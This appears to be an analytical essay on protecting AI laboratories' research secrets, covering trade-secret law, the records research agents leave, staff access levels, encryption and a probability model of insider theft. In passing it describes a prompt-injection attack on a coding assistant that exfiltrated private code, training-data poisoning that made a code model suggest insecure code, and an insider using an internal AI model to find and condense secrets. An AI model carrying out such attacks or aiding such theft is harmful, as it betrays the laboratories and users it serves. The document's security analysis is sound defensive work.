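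Using a trade secret can be unlawful even if the person carried it out only in memory. In *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker* (1999), which concerned agents who left an insurance firm and solicited its clients, the Washington State Supreme Court held that it made no difference whether the client information was written down or memorised. But employees may take their general skill and experience to a new job, and in research these are hard to separate from trade secrets. The two-sentence trick is probably a trade secret, but a hunch that the order of the data matters more than most people think could be ordinary expertise, even if the supervisor formed it by reading confidential results.

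Proof is harder still when there are no files. Unlike copying 40 folders, remembering a summary leaves no trace in access logs, and a competitor is free to use a method it discovers independently. Agents could make proof slightly easier. If the new employee tells an agent to try dropping the easy examples, the competitor's transcript will record that he suggested it and when, and a court could order the competitor to hand the transcript over. This is hypothetical, and a careful employee could pass the idea on in conversation instead.

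California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, gives employers little power to keep people away from competitors in the meantime. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids agreements that stop an employee from working for a rival after leaving, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024 this has also applied to agreements signed elsewhere. Courts in some other states can delay a move if the new job would inevitably lead the employee to use the old employer's secrets. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager out of a job at Quaker for several months on that ground. A California appeals court rejected the doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002) because it would in effect impose a non-compete agreement that the employee had never signed. The federal act also forbids judges to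 restrict someone's new job merely because of what the person knows, without evidence that the person is likely to misuse it.

The rules are different in Britain, where Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some Google DeepMind staff had non-compete agreements lasting up to a year. Much of what a person knows about a fast-moving field may be out of date after a year. A Californian laboratory cannot use a non-compete clause to impose a year's delay, but it can still enforce confidentiality agreements after an employee leaves.

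Two lawsuits by Elon Musk's company xAI show how much easier it is to take legal action over copied files than over a change of employer. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential material about its Grok models before accepting a job at OpenAI. Within days it won a temporary order restricting his work on generative AI. The following month it sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI was hiring xAI staff to obtain secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to file a revised one. xAI had alleged that some departing employees took files, but it had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged them to do so or that they used the material once they worked there. Both rulings came early and did not settle what anyone had actually done. If allegations of copied files and several departures were not enough to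 state a claim against the new employer, a case based only on what one supervisor remembers would be harder to bring.

### When nobody else understands the project

The laboratory has a separate problem if the departing supervisor was the only person who understood the work. It still has the code, the transcripts and the results, so it loses less than if a researcher had kept everything in a notebook or in her head. A successor can ask agents to explain the records. But the records may not include the supervisor's reasons for rejecting an option that looked promising, or the doubts that made her run another test.

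Software engineers call the number of people whose loss would stall a project its truck factor. Avelino and colleagues (2016) estimated that 65 per cent of 133 popular open-source projects had a truck factor of one or two. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino and colleagues, 2019) found that 16 per cent of 1,932 projects had at some point lost all their key developers. Only 41 per cent of those projects survived, by attracting new ones. An AI laboratory can assign someone to take over from an employee who leaves, so the survival rate there would probably be higher than among volunteer projects. The studies also mostly predate coding agents, which can make an unfamiliar codebase easier to understand.

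Dependence on one person can weaken security before anyone leaves. Managers who suspect a supervisor of mishandling secrets may hesitate to suspend her account if doing so would immediately stop her project. She may know this, and so may anyone trying to coerce her. And if only she can judge whether the agents' results make sense, nobody else is well placed to notice if she starts asking the agents for things her project does not need.

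A laboratory can reduce this dependence by having a second person follow each project closely enough to explain it. That person may not need to read every transcript if they discuss the agents' main results with the supervisor every week and run the project alone now and then. The drawback is that two people, instead of one, could then take the central idea to a competitor.

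## Which research records can supervisors and administrators reach?

While they work at a laboratory, supervisors can open far more records than they have read, whereas those who leave take what they remember. How much they can open depends on which records each experiment produces, where the laboratory stores them and which accounts have access. Laboratories publish little about these permissions, so this section relies mostly on how technology companies usually run such systems.

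### The records one experiment leaves

Suppose the supervisor who read about dropping easy training examples asks an agent to test the trick on a larger model. His request, or prompt, is the first record. It may be only two sentences long, but it contains the whole idea. The platform that runs the agents keeps it in his session history, where both he and whoever administers the platform can open it.

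The agent then writes a plan listing the runs it will launch and the computing time they need. If the supervisor posts the plan in his team's channel for comments, everyone in the channel can read it, including people who joined for some other project. The company's search tools may also index the plan. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an internal assistant that can draw on Slack messages, Google Docs and Notion pages. The system stores each document's permissions along with its text, so a search should return the plan only to people who could already open it.

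The agent saves its changes to the training code on a branch, a separate line of development in the code repository. Companies differ in how many people can read such a branch. Potvin and Levenberg (2016), in *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository*, wrote that most of Google's main repository was visible to everyone who used it, although the company could restrict files containing business-critical algorithms. In a repository run this way, every engineer could read the agent's changes unless somebody had restricted them. Branches also tend to remain after their experiments end. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list experimental branches and abandoned repositories among the places where poorly guarded copies of secrets may survive.

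To start the run, the agent writes a job configuration, a file that specifies which code and data to use, how many of the computing cluster's chips to reserve and the value of each setting. The file records the exact numbers, which the supervisor will soon forget. If the job fails, the engineers who maintain the cluster may need to read the file, whichever project the job belongs to.

During the run, the system records metrics, such as the model's error at each step, and plots them on a dashboard that other teams can often see. The curves alone would be of little use to a thief, but people often give runs descriptive names, and anyone who sees the list could work out the trick from a name like "drop-easy-restore-last-2pct".

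The transcript is the fullest record, with the commands the agent ran, including failed attempts, and the text it read. If the agent looked at another project's code to see how that team filtered its data, the transcript holds a copy of that code, and the permissions on the original file don't protect the copy. Other members of the agent's own project can probably open the transcript, because they may need to continue the work.

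When the run ends, the agent writes a summary for the supervisor, who may forward it to the research lead. The transcript goes to AI monitors, which flag some transcripts for people to review. Monitors need either a copy of each transcript or standing permission to read the original, so safety and security staff outside the project may also be able to open the transcripts.

The trick is in six of these seven records, and also in the metrics if the run's name reveals it. If the monitors keep their own copy of the transcript, that copy contains it too. Locking the code repository would protect only the code changes.

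### Three ways reach grows

**Agents inherit a person's permissions.** The simplest way to give an agent access is to let it act as the person who launched it. *The Data Agent Stack*, a technical newsletter, gives the example of Microsoft's "On-Behalf-Of" flow, which passes a user's identity and permissions along a chain of services. The user gains no new permissions, so a supervisor whose account could open the records of 12 secrets before he had agents can still open only those 12. But he might never have found half of them by himself, and an agent can search all the folders in minutes.

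Transcripts from a supervisor's agents can give his colleagues access to secrets that their own accounts don't cover. Suppose a researcher's account covers four of the laboratory's 40 secrets, and she can also read the transcripts of a project she shares with the supervisor. If his agent copies two secret methods into those transcripts from projects that are closed to her, the share of secrets she can read rises from 10 to 15 per cent, although nobody has changed her permissions.

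Developers are also under pressure to give agents wider permissions, because an agent that can't open a folder has to stop and ask. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) expect that models built to automate AI research will need extensive access to code, training infrastructure and computing power. They make this point about models that misbehave, but where agents use a person's permissions, that person must have the same extensive access.

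**A shared assistant may have wider permissions than the person asking.** An assistant that serves a whole company may have its own account, with access to anything its users might ask about. The system then has to check every request against the permissions of the person who made it. If that check is missing or faulty, employees can obtain material through the assistant that their own accounts cannot open. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the same problem in a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler had permission to write to a directory containing billing records. A user without that permission named the billing file as the place for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote it.

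Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list "autocomplete and code assistant leakage" among their attack vectors. If a company lets a coding assistant search its entire codebase, or trains the assistant on it, the assistant may complete a user's line of code with an algorithm from a repository that the user cannot open. Leaks through search are easier to prevent, because the system can check the user's permissions for each file before passing it to the model. A model trained on the codebase may reproduce the algorithm without opening any file, so there are no file permissions to check.

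According to the same report, research automation systems could leak compartmented information in this way, and security practitioners at leading AI companies see this as a growing concern. A system that runs experiments could presumably leak more than a coding assistant, since it handles results and failed attempts as well as code.

The report's two examples only weakly support its warning, because neither involves an employee who received a colleague's secret from an assistant with too much access. The first is CamoLeak, a vulnerability researchers demonstrated in GitHub's Copilot Chat in 2025, which allowed attackers to extract source code and passwords from private repositories by prompt injection (planting instructions in text that an AI system will read). The code came from the victims' own repositories, so limiting the assistant to each user's permissions would not have prevented the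 theft. In the second, researchers planted files in a code-completion model's training data to make it suggest insecure code, which is closer to sabotage than to a leak. A leak between colleagues through an assistant remains plausible, but no case has been documented at an AI laboratory.

OpenAI's data agent has the safer design. According to Xu and colleagues, users can query only the tables they already have permission to open. If they lack permission, the agent tells them so or uses another dataset they can open. The agent's memory may be a gap, because users can save a correction for everyone, which the agent may then use to answer other people's questions. In one case, the useful detail was the exact text needed to identify a particular experiment. Xu and colleagues do not say whether a shared memory keeps the restrictions of the data it came from. If it doesn't, a note about a confidential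 experiment could reach the whole company.

**Central stores gather many projects' records.** In January 2026, OpenAI's data platform had more than 3,500 internal users and held over 600 petabytes (600 million gigabytes) in 70,000 datasets. Emma Tang, who worked on the company's data agent, says in VentureBeat's *OpenAI's AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees* that her team introduced the agent one department at a time, but the departments' material eventually ended up in one shared database. An executive can now ask the agent a single question that draws on sales, engineering and product figures.

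These examples are mostly about business data, and neither account gives the number of research transcripts, if any, on the platform. But a laboratory has similar reasons to put its research records in one place. Agents could search earlier projects for approaches that failed, and monitors would have a single store to read. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies to centralise secrets as far as they can, so that there are fewer copies on laptops and in chat channels, while dividing the secrets into compartments.

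A central store can limit what each user sees, but it gives the people who run it access to more records and makes mistakes more damaging. Adding the wrong group to one project's folder exposes that project, while the same mistake at the top level of the store could expose all 40 secrets. Such mistakes are common enough to matter. The same RAND report cites a finding that organisations unintentionally disclosed information in more than 11 per cent of reported data breaches in the United States.

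### Five roles compared

In the table below, "documented" means a practice described by OpenAI, Anthropic, or reporters who interviewed staff. The other entries are inferences from ordinary computing practice, and a particular laboratory may be much stricter or looser.

| Role | Likely reach | Likely understanding | What limits access | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project supervisor | Every record of their own projects, plus any code open to the whole company | Good on the direction and main results, patchier on exact settings | Membership of each project and permissions on each store | Documented: OpenAI's data agent applies each user's existing permissions. Inferred: how many research records a supervisor can open |
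| Research lead over many projects | Summaries from all of those projects, and probably transcripts on request | Broad, and deepest in the areas where they have worked themselves | Formal limits may be few, since colleagues rarely refuse a senior person | Documented: senior leaders at OpenAI can query several departments' data together. Inferred: that research records work the same way |
| Reviewer of flagged transcripts | Flagged transcripts from any project, and possibly the whole monitoring store | May be expert, but sees fragments of each project | A review tool that displays only selected cases | Documented: Anthropic has people who review flagged transcripts. Inferred: what else those people can open |
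| Infrastructure administrator | Potentially every record on the systems they run, including backups | Usually low, except among those who also work on training systems | Encryption keys held elsewhere, and restrictions on administrator rights | Inferred |
| Outside contractor | Anything from one folder to a whole system, depending on the job | Ranges from almost none to expert | Contract terms, an expiry date on the account and a company-managed laptop | Inferred |

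Reviewers may be able to open far more records than they read. A team that reads about 50 transcripts a week, as Anthropic's does, will see very little of its laboratory's research. But if its members can search the monitoring store for context, each of them may have almost as much access as an administrator, along with enough expertise to recognise a valuable method.

The contractor row is vague because the word "contractor" describes how a person is employed, not which records they can open. A contractor may label data in a single folder or administer the whole storage system. Edward Snowden was a contractor with administrator's rights when he copied files from the US National Security Agency. A laboratory that counted only its own employees would therefore miss any contractors with wide access.

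Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies tell regulators approximately how many employees and contractors hold each tier of access, and who reviews the output of their monitoring systems. They suggest sending the details on insiders confidentially, because a malicious insider could exploit that information. The tiers they list cover access to models, such as permission to query a model, retrain it or open its weights. Counts by these tiers would not show that someone who can only query a model also has access to half of the laboratory's transcripts.

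### Administrators and encryption keys

A storage administrator has to restore deleted files, move projects between machines and find out why a job can't read its data. She may have to do this at night, for a team she has never met. Many systems therefore give administrators root access, the right to read and change everything on a machine. She can do her job without knowing what any of the files mean. Researchers, by contrast, usually get access to a project because they are going to work on it, so their access and their understanding tend to grow together.

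Some administrators can reach a project's records without root access to the storage. Someone who runs the identity system, which controls group membership, could add herself to the project's access list and open its records like any other member.

Encryption can remove most of this access, but only if the laboratory keeps the keys separate from the encrypted records. Whole-disk encryption, which is common, protects the files if someone steals the drive, but it doesn't stop an administrator from reading them while the machine is running. The machine decrypts files for anyone with permission to read them, and an administrator has permission to read them all.

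To keep the administrator from reading the records, the laboratory has to encrypt them before they reach her system and keep the keys in another system that she does not control. She can then still copy, move and back up all 40 folders, but she cannot read them. If she can grant herself the use of the keys, the encryption will not stop her, though doing so may leave a log entry. A laboratory can go further and split control of a key between several people.

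The machines agents work on are harder to protect. An agent can't edit encrypted code, so the code has to be readable in the machine's memory while the agent uses it, and someone with root access may be able to read it too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore include encrypted memory at ISL4, where the hardware supports it, and operating-system controls that stop a privileged user in one compartment from inspecting programs in another. Each compartment also has its own keys. In their hypothetical company, an attacker with root access to every server in one compartment learns nothing about the neighbouring one. An administrator at ISL4 might still be able to read everything in her own compartment, so the benefit depends on how many secrets that compartment contains.

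### AI models as an aid to an insider

An administrator may not know which of the 40 folders are worth stealing, which gives a laboratory some protection, but a capable AI model could help her find out.

Delaney and colleagues argue that a company's internal models make insiders more dangerous because one person can use them to do much more damage, and because the models are themselves valuable targets for theft or sabotage. Companies generally use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and some staff work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters. In an earlier IAPS report, *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney judged that the industry's security was probably not good enough to protect such systems from advanced attackers. Delaney and colleagues also quote Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company acknowledged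 that its security standard did not cover sophisticated insiders.

The IAPS guide focuses on sabotage of AI research, catastrophic misuse (such as building biological weapons) and theft of model weights. It does not list theft of research secrets among its main harms, so applying the argument to them is an inference, though it seems a reasonable one. An administrator could ask an assistant to search every project, pick out the five methods with the largest gains and write instructions that another company's engineers could follow. An expert might need weeks to do the same work by hand.

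Delaney and colleagues propose judging an internal model by what it adds to publicly available tools. After the files are stolen, a public model may be able to explain them almost as well as the internal one. The internal model has a bigger advantage before the theft, because it is already connected to the records. With its help, the administrator could take two pages of notes instead of 40 folders, and software that flags unusually large transfers would be less likely to detect the theft.

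She would also leave evidence, because her conversation with the assistant is a record. The guide recommends that companies report whether they log all use of internal models, whether they look for unusual patterns in the logs and whether the models refuse clearly harmful instructions from authorised users. A refusal is hard to rely on here because a research lead might ask for the same comparison of five methods before a planning meeting. To refuse, the model would have to detect that an administrator had no reason to want the comparison.

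Apollo Research reports that some AI companies make internal AI systems available to everyone at the company, while others limit them to selected teams or executives.

### Does reach have to widen?

Supervising research agents does not require wide access to records. A laboratory can give the agents on each project a separate account that opens only that project's records. An agent testing the order of training data then cannot copy another team's code into its transcript, even if its supervisor has access to that code.

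Narrow agent accounts do not reduce the supervisor's own reach. If his account opens the records of 12 secrets and his current projects involve only four, somebody still has to remove his access to the other eight, which would cut his reach from 30 to 10 per cent. A supervisor whose projects involve all 12 would have to give up some projects or do without some of the records to reduce his reach.

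Supervisors could look at results instead of transcripts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues show how this could work in an invented company. At ISL2, Dr Chen no longer receives the training recipe when she asks how it depends on the data. Instead, the other team's leader sends a summary of that relationship, which is all she needs to choose her own data. A supervisor could likewise see that a method cut computing costs by 5 per cent and passed its checks, without seeing its settings.

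This arrangement suits Dr Chen better than it would suit a supervisor, because she only has to use the result, while he has to decide whether to believe it. An agent may have tested the method on data it had already used for training, and the summary might not mention this. Without the transcript, he would be approving an expensive run largely on trust. Withholding the transcript also wouldn't keep the trick secret from him if the summary explained it, even in two sentences.

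Separating records by project also slows research. Suppose agents on three projects each spend 200 hours discovering that the same data filter doesn't work. With a shared store, the second and third projects could have read about the first one's failure and saved a total of 400 hours. Somebody also has to define the projects, answer requests for exceptions and restart agents that stopped to wait for an answer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security measures to constrain daily work noticeably from ISL3 upwards, and the experts they consulted disagreed about whether the stricter measures were worth the lost productivity.

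Safety monitoring is harder to confine to one project, because agents anywhere in the laboratory might misbehave. The laboratory could let an AI monitor read every transcript but show human reviewers only the passages it flagged. The reviewers would then have less context for their decisions. They could ask the project's staff for more, but that would be a bad idea if one of those staff was under suspicion.

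Some companies may have limited employees' access very little even before they used agents. In the RAND report's scenario for ISL1, which it labels "current best practice", any employee who can log in can open any secret. The scenario is an illustration, not a survey of real companies. Where it is accurate, each employee can already open nearly everything, so agents cannot widen that access much. But agents can still add detail to the records and make them quicker to search, so the same permissions would expose more.

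## Does concentrating access raise or lower the expected loss?

A simple probability model can show whether giving fewer people broader access lowers a laboratory's expected loss. Nobody has published the figures required for a real company, so the figures below describe a hypothetical laboratory.

Suppose that person *i* betrays the laboratory's trust in a given year with probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, and then takes everything within their reach, *r*<sub>*i*</sub>. Betrayal here includes theft under coercion but not carelessness. If people act independently, the chance of at least one betrayal in the year is

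1 − Π(1 − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>),

where Π means multiplying together the terms for all members of staff. The expected loss is the average over many imagined years, as a share of the total value of the laboratory's secrets:

Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub>*r*<sub>*i*</sub>.

Someone with a 1 per cent chance of betrayal and a reach of 50 per cent adds half a percentage point to this sum. The sum treats all secrets as equally valuable, and it counts a secret twice if two people steal it in the same year. Unlike the first formula, it holds even if people do not act independently. If a round of dismissals angers ten people at once, they may betray in the same year, but the average over many years stays the same.

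### One laboratory before and after automation

In this example, everyone has the same *p* of 0.2 per cent, or one person in 500 each year. Before automation, the laboratory has 500 researchers and five infrastructure administrators. Afterwards, it has 50 supervisors, and the same five administrators run a central store that holds every research record.

| Group | People | Reach of each | Expected loss per year |
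|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, before | 500 | 2% | 2.0% |
| Administrators, before | 5 | 40% | 0.4% |
| Supervisors, after | 50 | 20% | 2.0% |
| Administrators, after | 5 | 100% | 1.0% |

The chance of any betrayal falls from about 64 per cent to 10 per cent, but the expected loss rises from 2.4 to 3.0 per cent. Replacing the researchers with supervisors does not change the expected loss, because there are a tenth as many supervisors, each with ten times the reach. The whole increase comes from the five administrators.

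If everyone has the same *p*, the expected loss is *p* multiplied by the average number of people who can open any one secret. That number is the sum of everyone's reach, which is 12 before automation and 15 afterwards. A laboratory could therefore work out whether automation raises or lowers its expected loss by checking its permission settings for the number of accounts that can open each secret, without knowing *p*. This method counts a secret twice if two people steal it, but the effect is small. If exactly 12 people can open each secret, the chance that at least one of them steals it is 2.37 per cent, and with 15 people it is 2.96 per cent.

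Cutting *p* by a fifth, to 0.16 per cent, would bring the expected loss back to 2.4 per cent, and closer vetting of a smaller staff might achieve that cut. If the administrators alone became more trustworthy, their *p* would have to fall further, to 0.08 per cent. Dividing the records so that each supervisor could open 14 per cent of the secrets instead of 20 would also be enough.

The example assumes that the staff shrinks, which may not happen. If the laboratory kept all 500 researchers as supervisors and gave each a reach of 20 per cent, the chance of a betrayal would stay at 64 per cent, but the expected loss would rise to 21 per cent (about 19 per cent after removing the double counting). Agents are therefore much more dangerous to a laboratory's secrets if they widen everyone's access without reducing the number of people who have it.

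Laboratories with similar expected losses can also differ in how often they lose secrets and how much they lose each time. Before automation, the laboratory in this example would suffer about ten betrayals a decade, losing an average of 2.4 per cent of its secrets each time. Afterwards it would suffer about one a decade, with an average loss of 27 per cent. It would also face a 1 per cent chance each year that an administrator takes everything, whereas previously no single person could take more than 40 per cent. A company that can survive losing one method but not losing its whole lead might prefer the old arrangement, even if the expected losses were equal.

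Reach also leaves out personal knowledge. The 500 researchers probably had more of it than the 50 supervisors would, so the model understates the advantage of having supervisors instead. But if the laboratory dismissed 450 researchers to make the change, they would all leave within a short time and take their knowledge with them. Neither set of figures includes this one-off risk.

### How secrets combine in value

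So far, we have assumed that stealing ten secrets does ten times as much harm as stealing one. We can change this by making the harm from a theft *r*<sup>*a*</sup> instead of *r* and keeping everything else the same.

If *a* is 2, harm grows as the square of reach. Someone who takes a fifth of the secrets does only 4 per cent of the maximum harm, because the secrets are worth more together. The expected loss then rises sevenfold, from 0.2 to 1.4 per cent. If *a* is ½, harm grows as the square root of reach, and a thief with a fifth of the secrets does 45 per cent of the maximum harm, because the first few provide most of the gain. The expected loss then falls from 14.8 to 5.5 per cent. (The first figure is somewhat too high, because it adds up the harm from separate thefts. If a single buyer pooled everything, it would be between 11 and 12 per cent.)

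The two arrangements have the same expected loss when *a* is about 0.9. Mildly diminishing returns are therefore enough to make concentration the safer choice in this laboratory, so the result depends heavily on how secrets combine.

The account of research secrets by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues offers some support for both curves. A thief may use a single compact idea "to close a specific capability gap" without copying a whole system, which favours the square root when the thief is a strong competitor with a working training pipeline. The square fits better when the recipient wants to build a comparable system from scratch, since it may gain little from half a pipeline. The report also recommends dividing information, partly to reduce the number of people with complete knowledge. This measure matters most if a complete set is worth more than the sum of its parts, which is again closer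 to the square.

The square-root curve, however, requires secrets to be substitutes, so that a thief who already has one gains less from the next. Two methods for removing the same waste from a training run would be substitutes, for example. It is not enough for secrets to be compact and valuable. Suppose one secret holds nearly all of a laboratory's value. A supervisor who can open 20 per cent of the secrets, chosen without regard to value, has a 20 per cent chance of access to that one. On average the loss is still proportional to reach, and concentration still raises it from 2.4 to 3.0 per cent.

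The benefits of other secrets compound. If 40 methods each make training 5 per cent more efficient, together they multiply the value of a competitor's computers by 1.05<sup>40</sup>, or about seven. A thief who took eight of them, a fifth of the total, would get only about 8 per cent of the total efficiency gain. By this measure, harm grows faster than the number of methods stolen. But if the competitor cares about how many months of research it has saved, each method saves about the same amount of time, and the harm is proportional to the number stolen. How harm grows therefore depends on what the laboratory is trying to protect as well as on the secrets themselves.

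Cold War industrial espionage provides some historical evidence. *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) describes work by the economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson, who matched information from East German spies to the West German industries it came from. They estimated that, without the spying, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. Relatively few high-quality pieces of information produced most of the gain. This counts against the idea that a thief needs a nearly complete set of secrets, but it could mean either that secrets substitute for one another or that a few are valuable and most are worth little.

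The East German gains eventually fell almost to zero because the stolen technology had become too advanced for the country's factories. A complete set of research records might likewise be of little use to a recipient without enough computers or engineers. But the most likely buyers of a laboratory's secrets are companies and states that can use them, and many of these will already have their own training pipelines. For them, the proportional and square-root curves seem more realistic than the square curve, though this is only a judgement.

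### When recruiters have fewer people to approach

The model also assumes that a person's chance of betrayal stays the same when nine-tenths of their colleagues lose access. That assumption would be wrong if some betrayals begin with an outsider looking for someone to recruit.

Suppose recruiters cause half of the original *p*, or 0.1 percentage points per person. Across 505 people, that is about one recruitment every two years. If the same effort produces as many recruits from only 55 people, each person's risk of recruitment rises to about 0.92 per cent. Adding the 0.1 per cent of people who would have betrayed the laboratory anyway gives a new *p* of about 1.0 per cent. The expected loss becomes about 15 per cent, five times what it was when *p* stayed constant. The chance of any betrayal in a year is then 43 per cent, which is still lower than before automation.

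Half may be too large a share. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, a study for the US Defense Department, examined 67 Americans who had begun committing espionage-related offences since 1990. Of these, 60 per cent volunteered and 40 per cent were recruited. Foreign intelligence services recruited 60 per cent of the second group, or about 24 per cent of all the offenders (0.4 × 0.6), and family or friends recruited the rest. The offenders were mostly civil servants, military personnel and contractors, and the study includes only people whom the authorities identified. Professionally managed spies may be harder to catch than volunteers, so 24 per cent may be too low.

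The next table shows the expected loss for each way the secrets' values might combine. The last three columns assume that recruiters originally caused 0, 24 or 50 per cent of *p*, and that their effort is fixed.

| Harm grows as | Before automation | After, no recruiters | After, 24% | After, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The square of reach | 0.2% | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| Reach | 2.4% | 3.0% | 8.9% | 15.3% |
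| The square root of reach | 14.8% | 5.5% | 16.2% | 27.9% |

With a fixed recruiting effort, concentrating access can raise the expected loss even where one secret provides most of the gain. In the bottom row, the expected loss returns to its original level once recruiters account for about 21 per cent of *p*. Herbig's figure for foreign services is slightly higher, but it is much too uncertain to show whether concentration would raise the loss.

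Recruiters' total effort is plausibly fixed, at least in the short run, because a foreign service may assign a team and a budget to a laboratory before it knows which employees to approach. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly define their grades of attacker by the people, time and money available for a particular operation. If such a team faces 55 people instead of 505, it can spend about nine times as long on each, learning about their debts, families and disappointments.

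More effort may not produce proportionally more recruits. The team may already have approached the most vulnerable people, and the rest may be hard to persuade however long it spends. Each failed approach also risks exposing the operation, because the target can report it to a security team that now has fewer people to watch. A service that makes no progress might switch to hacking or try another laboratory. All of these would keep the new *p* below 1.0 per cent.

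Recruiters may also have been selective from the start. If they always pursued only the five administrators, reducing the number of researchers would not change their targets. The part of the loss due to recruitment would rise 2.5-fold, because each administrator's reach grew from 40 to 100 per cent. It would rise eleven- or twelvefold if recruiters chose people at random both before and after automation.

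Recruiting effort could also grow, because each recruit is worth more. A supervisor with ten times a researcher's reach can justify a bigger bribe, and an intelligence service that once ignored the laboratory might now target it. Greater reach may also tempt volunteers, since they have more to sell. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses a related point by the philosopher Charles Pigden, who calls a conspiracy "defectible" when the costs of defecting from it are low and the rewards are high. On this view *p* depends partly on *r*, so a laboratory that widens someone's access may also change their chance of betrayal. Most people can't be bribed, though, and money was a motive for only 28 per cent of the recent offenders Herbig studied. Sixty-eight per cent received no payment.

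### How likely is betrayal?

None of the comparisons above depends much on whether *p* starts at 0.2 per cent or at a hundredth of that, because a lower *p* reduces the losses before and after automation by the same factor. But *p* does determine whether a 3 per cent expected loss is realistic, and so how much inconvenience a laboratory should accept to reduce it.

Records of American espionage point to a far lower rate. Nowrasteh counted 1,485 identified spies on American soil between 1990 and 2019. That is about one person in 6.5 million each year, according to a summary by the Cato Institute, the think tank that published the research. This rate is a poor guide to the risk in a laboratory, because most of the population has no secrets to steal. Many of the offences also differ from the theft of a training method. Arms-export violations make up about two-thirds of the offences against the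 government, and private firms were the victims in only 16.3 per cent of cases.

People with security clearances are a better comparison. Herbig's 67 offenders began offending between 1990 and 2015, at an average of 2.6 a year. The Federation of American Scientists puts the number of clearances at around 3.2 million in 1993, and its *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012* gives 4.9 million people for October 2012. Dividing 2.6 by these totals gives an annual rate between one in 1.2 million and one in 1.9 million. The calculation is rough, and some of the 67 had no clearance, but the rate is thousands of times lower than 0.2 per cent.

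Several differences could narrow that gap. The rate includes only offenders whom the authorities identified. Many people with clearances see little that a foreign state would want, while every supervisor in the hypothetical laboratory can open a fifth of its secrets. An employee who copies files for a new job at a domestic competitor also betrays the laboratory, but may never appear in a study of espionage. If the authorities identify one offender in ten, and a laboratory's staff are 100 times as likely to offend as the average person with a clearance, a starting rate of one in 1.5 million gives a *p* of about 0.07 per cent. Both multipliers are guesses, and a tenfold change in either would change *p* tenfold.

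Another approach starts from secrets that did come out. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated the annual chance that any one participant exposes a conspiracy, whether on purpose or by accident. He used three cases: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study in which American officials left men with syphilis untreated, and a scandal over unreliable forensic science at the FBI. For each case he took the number of people involved, *N*, and the years until exposure, *t*. He then assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by that time, which gives a lower bound of

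*p* = 1 − (1 − ln 2 / *t*)<sup>1/*N*</sup>.

PRISM involved 30,000 people over six years, which gives a *p* of about four in a million a year. Tuskegee involved 6,700 people over 25 years and gives almost the same rate. The FBI case involved 500 people over six years and gives a rate of 245 in a million, which is 60 times higher. At the lowest rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5 per cent chance of exposure, but at the highest rate only about 42 could. Grimes's range therefore doesn't settle whether a group of 505 people, or even one of 55, is small enough to keep a secret.

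The estimates depend mainly on how many people knew. Grimes chose large totals to be generous to conspirators, and acknowledges that far fewer than 30,000 NSA employees would have known about PRISM. Only 28 FBI agents worked on the disputed hair analysis. Using 28 in the formula instead of his 500 raises *p* to 0.44 per cent, more than twice the hypothetical laboratory's rate.

Grimes also considered only conspiracies that had come to light. If other groups kept their secrets indefinitely, the average *p* could be lower than any of his estimates. He accepts that this could introduce bias but thinks his generous assumptions more than compensate. The Tuskegee study is also an odd example of a secret, because its researchers published results in medical journals for decades.

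The 2016 formula also has a mathematical error. It multiplies the whole elapsed time by a failure rate based on the number of conspirators still alive. In one of Grimes's examples, the chance that a conspiracy has failed peaks at 38 per cent after 29 years and then declines as its members die, even though an exposed secret cannot become secret again. His later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, avoids the error by adding up the risk over time. The three estimates of *p* are unaffected because they assume a constant number of people.

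A more basic difficulty is that Grimes's cases involved wrongdoing. The FBI scientist Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about bad forensic evidence before he exposed it. Few employees will feel a similar duty to reveal a better way of ordering training data. They may share it for other reasons, such as a job offer, and may do so privately, so their employer never finds out. Grimes's *p* measures public exposure, and nobody knows how well it predicts secret theft.

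### When more people mean less security

Adding trustworthy people to a sensitive operation may not make it safer. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that putting more guards at American nuclear sites could increase the risk they were meant to reduce. The paper examined calls for more guards after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

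One reason extra guards can reduce security is what engineers call a common-mode error, a single fault that makes every component fail. A second aircraft engine protects against the failure of the first, but each extra engine also adds a chance of a fire that destroys the whole aircraft. Likewise, each extra guard might help stop an attack or be working with the attackers. Sagan's other two reasons are that guards may make less effort because they expect their colleagues to act (social shirking), and that an organisation that feels better protected may take more risks (overcompensation).

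The first reason applies even more strongly to secrets than to nuclear sites. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, pointed out in a reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), that one traitor among five guards facing three attackers could be disastrous, while one among 20 might make little difference. Adding loyal researchers does not protect a secret in this way, because they cannot take it back once a colleague has sold it. Each additional person with access is another way for the secret to get out, unless the others make that person less likely to steal it.

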